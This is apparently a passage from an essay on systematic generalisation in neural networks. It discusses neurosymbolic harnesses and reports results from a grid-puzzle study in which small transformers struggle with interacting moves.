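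Each copy of the model then handles only a short, familiar kind of input. Zhang and colleagues call such harnesses neurosymbolic, because the model determines how to divide the problem but ordinary code combines the results. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the system generalises to longer tasks because part of it is a symbol system, and a defender of networks could reply that a network wrote the code.

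Longer inputs are only one source of difficulty. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) point out that a SCAN command already specifies which actions to take, so the network only has to interpret it. They designed a puzzle in which a network sees two six-by-six grids of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Each move shifts or swaps rows or columns, or rotates a small block, so later moves can undo much of what earlier ones did.

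Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million puzzles. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of new puzzles generated the same way as the training puzzles. It solved 55.3% of a set that included many combinations of moves whose effects largely cancel out, and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap remained when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It almost disappeared when the researchers limited how much the moves interacted, or when they gave the network every move except the last.

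These transformers are tiny compared with current language models, and performance rose steadily with size, from 16.1% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest. The puzzle also requires search. A person could understand all the moves and carry out any series of them but still be unable to find the series that solves a given puzzle.
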